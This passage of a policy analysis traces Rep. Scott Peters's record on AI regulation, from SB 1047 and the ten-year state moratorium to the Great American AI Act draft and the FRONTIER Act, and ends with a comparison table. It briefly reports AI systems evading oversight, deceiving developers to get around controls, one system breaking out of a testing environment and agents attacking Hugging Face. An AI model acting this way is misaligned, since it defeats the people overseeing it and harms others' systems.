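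A few days after the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, wrote to Pelosi and the California members who had asked for it. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the group urged them to pass national safeguards, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked. It put whistleblower protection first because some AI companies had used nondisclosure agreements that kept employees from telling federal officials about risks. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted what was apparently the same letter, which reminded the members that they had cited "ongoing work in Congress" as an alternative to the state bill.

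In 2025, Newsom signed a later bill by Wiener that set transparency and safety requirements for developers of frontier models. In November 2026, Wiener won the House seat that Pelosi is giving up, after a tight race in which she endorsed his Democratic opponent (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He and Peters will serve together in the House from January 2027.

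Wiener now wants to go much further than SB 1047 would have. At an event on December 3, he called for Congress to act within its first 100 days. He wants it to block AI systems from improving themselves, at least until strong safeguards exist, and to limit the computing power companies can use to develop new models. Lotz also quoted him as saying the country needs "a real regulator" for AI.

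## Which federal AI rules has he backed?

Peters has backed two federal AI proposals, the broad Great American AI Act draft in June 2026 and the narrower FRONTIER Act that July. Both would make the biggest AI developers publish safety plans and hire outside auditors, and would stop states from writing certain AI rules. He accepts this kind of federal preemption in principle, but in 2025 he opposed a version that would have lasted ten years.

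### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Under the text quoted in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025), no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The ban was attached to $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with AI. That link mattered because senators can strike provisions that have too little to do with the budget.

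The Energy and Commerce Committee debated the ban on the night of May 13. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's top Democrat, offered an amendment to remove it. Peters argued that preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to the length of this ban, according to a summary of the meeting, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). S&P Global (2025) also reported that he would support federal preemption but thought a decade was too long. Other Democrats went further, including Doris Matsui of California, who opposed any ban that would stop states from protecting their own consumers.

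Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, replied that the ban would apply only until Congress passed its own law, and that nobody wanted it to last ten years. But Peters had a point about the length, because companies exempt from state rules for ten years would have had little reason to want federal ones.

Pallone's amendment failed 24–29, and the committee then approved that part of the bill 29–24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). The tallies don't include names, but the committee had 24 Democrats and the second vote followed party lines, so Peters almost certainly voted to remove the ban and then against the part of the bill that contained it. The committee's *Roll Call Vote # 12* (2025) shows him voting with his party on another amendment to the same part of the bill.

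The House passed the whole bill 215–214 on May 22, with the ban slightly reworded, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Peters and every other House Democrat voted no, but the bill also covered taxes and health care, so that vote is poor evidence of his views on AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

That November, some Republicans tried to revive the ban in the annual defense bill. Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) and 80 other House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047 with Peters, signed this one, but Peters did not. Pallone, who had led the fight against the ban in committee, didn't sign either, so the missing signature doesn't show that Peters had changed his mind.

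### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Peters joined Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, in releasing a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana also joined them.

The draft placed its main duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), each would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of unreleased models and the company's internal use of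 its models, including the risk that a model might evade oversight. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

Outside auditors would check each large developer twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license these auditors and could order extra audits. The auditors would have to judge whether a company had followed the law and whether its precautions were good enough, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

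Besides covering frontier models, the draft included protections for whistleblowers, penalties for some AI-assisted crimes, grants for AI education and a research hub on AI and jobs. It would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Peters had supported such sharing since his first year in Congress.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting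 it.

Peters praised Trahan and Obernolte but was more cautious than most other supporters. In his statement in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), he said the draft wouldn't deal with every problem businesses and families would face, but was "an encouraging first step". He added, "I really want to hear how the people affected feel about it."

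### Objections to the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu of California, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, praised Obernolte and Trahan for taking on a difficult subject but objected to the three-year override of state laws. He said Congress needed "a very strong federal standard" if it was going to limit what states could do.

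Safety groups made a similar argument. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

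The sponsors answered that frontier safety was a national matter, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules. Houchin argued that fifty different state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that the draft left states free to protect children. These answers don't address Carson's main worry, that a state couldn't go beyond the federal rules if they turned out to be too weak.

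The three-year limit was a better answer, but CAISI's authority would also have ended after three years. States would have regained their powers just as the federal system lost the body that licensed its auditors. Congress would have had to renew the law or pass a new one.

Trahan also said the draft "protects workers". But apart from the whistleblower rules, its labor provisions mostly covered research, data collection and training, which may explain why it didn't persuade unions.

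Objections also came from the right and from industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

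Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It kept the draft's core rules for frontier models and dropped most of the rest, including the education grants, the jobs research and the whistleblower protections. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

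The lowest tier would cover any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). When the developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it would have to publish a report, often called a model card, describing the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk done under the developer's safety framework.

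These developers would also have to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls would also count if the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behavior. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

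A frontier developer counts as "large" if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it. They would also have to register with the Commerce Department and normally send it a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

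The top tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would need a second kind of auditor, licensed by the government, to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it were fairly dangerous.

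The licensing system partly addresses a complaint, made in the 2024 letter Peters signed, that the science of AI safety was too young to support a law. Auditors would propose their own methods for testing models, which the bill doesn't specify. The under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. But the approach depends on having enough qualified auditors who are independent of the AI industry. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report on that every year.

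The bill also gives the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could bring up to ten years in prison. Companies would get some protection too, since no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route.

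One weakness is that the under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

### Which state laws it would displace

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's, but it has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reports of safety incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the sponsors had in mind. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Trahan had signed Matsui's 2025 letter, which praised SB 53 as "a common-sense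 framework".

States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, set rules for their own agencies and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. The two California laws on training data and watermarking would probably survive, because the bill covers disclosures only when they concern catastrophic risk. A state could arguably require developers to be able to shut down their models, as SB 1047 would have, since that isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, but a court might have to decide.

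Carson's objection therefore applies to fewer laws than it did in June, but it is stronger for those laws. If the federal rules proved too weak, states would have to wait for Congress to improve them, however long that took. The narrower bill did win endorsements from several AI safety organizations and industry, according to Trahan's office.

### Peters's reasons and the bill's prospects

Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) includes Peters's July statement that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" and that Congress had to act "before this technology outruns us". Peters said he had supported the June draft so that its authors could develop a better bill, and that advice from researchers, experts and civil society groups had produced one. He also preferred uniform national standards to "a fifty-state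 patchwork".

Peters didn't name a particular danger or say when the window would close. Houchin was more specific, citing an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Peters also didn't discuss the bill's lack of an end date. In 2025 he had said ten years was too long for preemption, but this bill's preemption would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. The two positions are compatible if his concern in 2025 was blocking state laws without federal rules to replace them, but he had objected to the length.

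The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September, and the bill doesn't appear to have moved since. Even among the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will die and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

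After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a September 16 letter urging House leaders to act immediately on AI. Peters wasn't among the ten signers listed in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Obernolte and Franklin signed, but Houchin and Subramanyam didn't, so half of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors didn't sign.

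### How it compares with SB 1047

The FRONTIER Act, which Peters supports, has a lot in common with SB 1047, which he opposed. Both use the same computing threshold and rely on written safety plans and outside audits. One objection in the 2024 letter was that SB 1047 concentrated on extreme and hypothetical dangers, but the FRONTIER Act deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk. In some ways the federal bill is tougher, because the government could fine a company before anything had gone wrong and could order it to stop using a model.

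The FRONTIER Act differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it would set one national standard and would not create a new duty of care for harm that a model causes. These differences fit Peters's stated dislike of a patchwork of state laws and his usual sympathy for business, though he hasn't said they explain his change of position. The table describes SB 1047 as it stood when the governor vetoed it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
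|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies |
| Duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit and incident reports; no release of models posing an unreasonable risk | Model cards and incident reports for all; frameworks and yearly audits for large developers; licensed auditors for the largest |
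| Enforcement | State attorney general, once a critical harm was imminent or had happened; fines of up to 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general; fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders from the commerce secretary |
| Liability | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, in some cases even after others altered their models | No new liability for harm caused by a model; existing general laws still apply; licensed auditors mostly immune from lawsuits |
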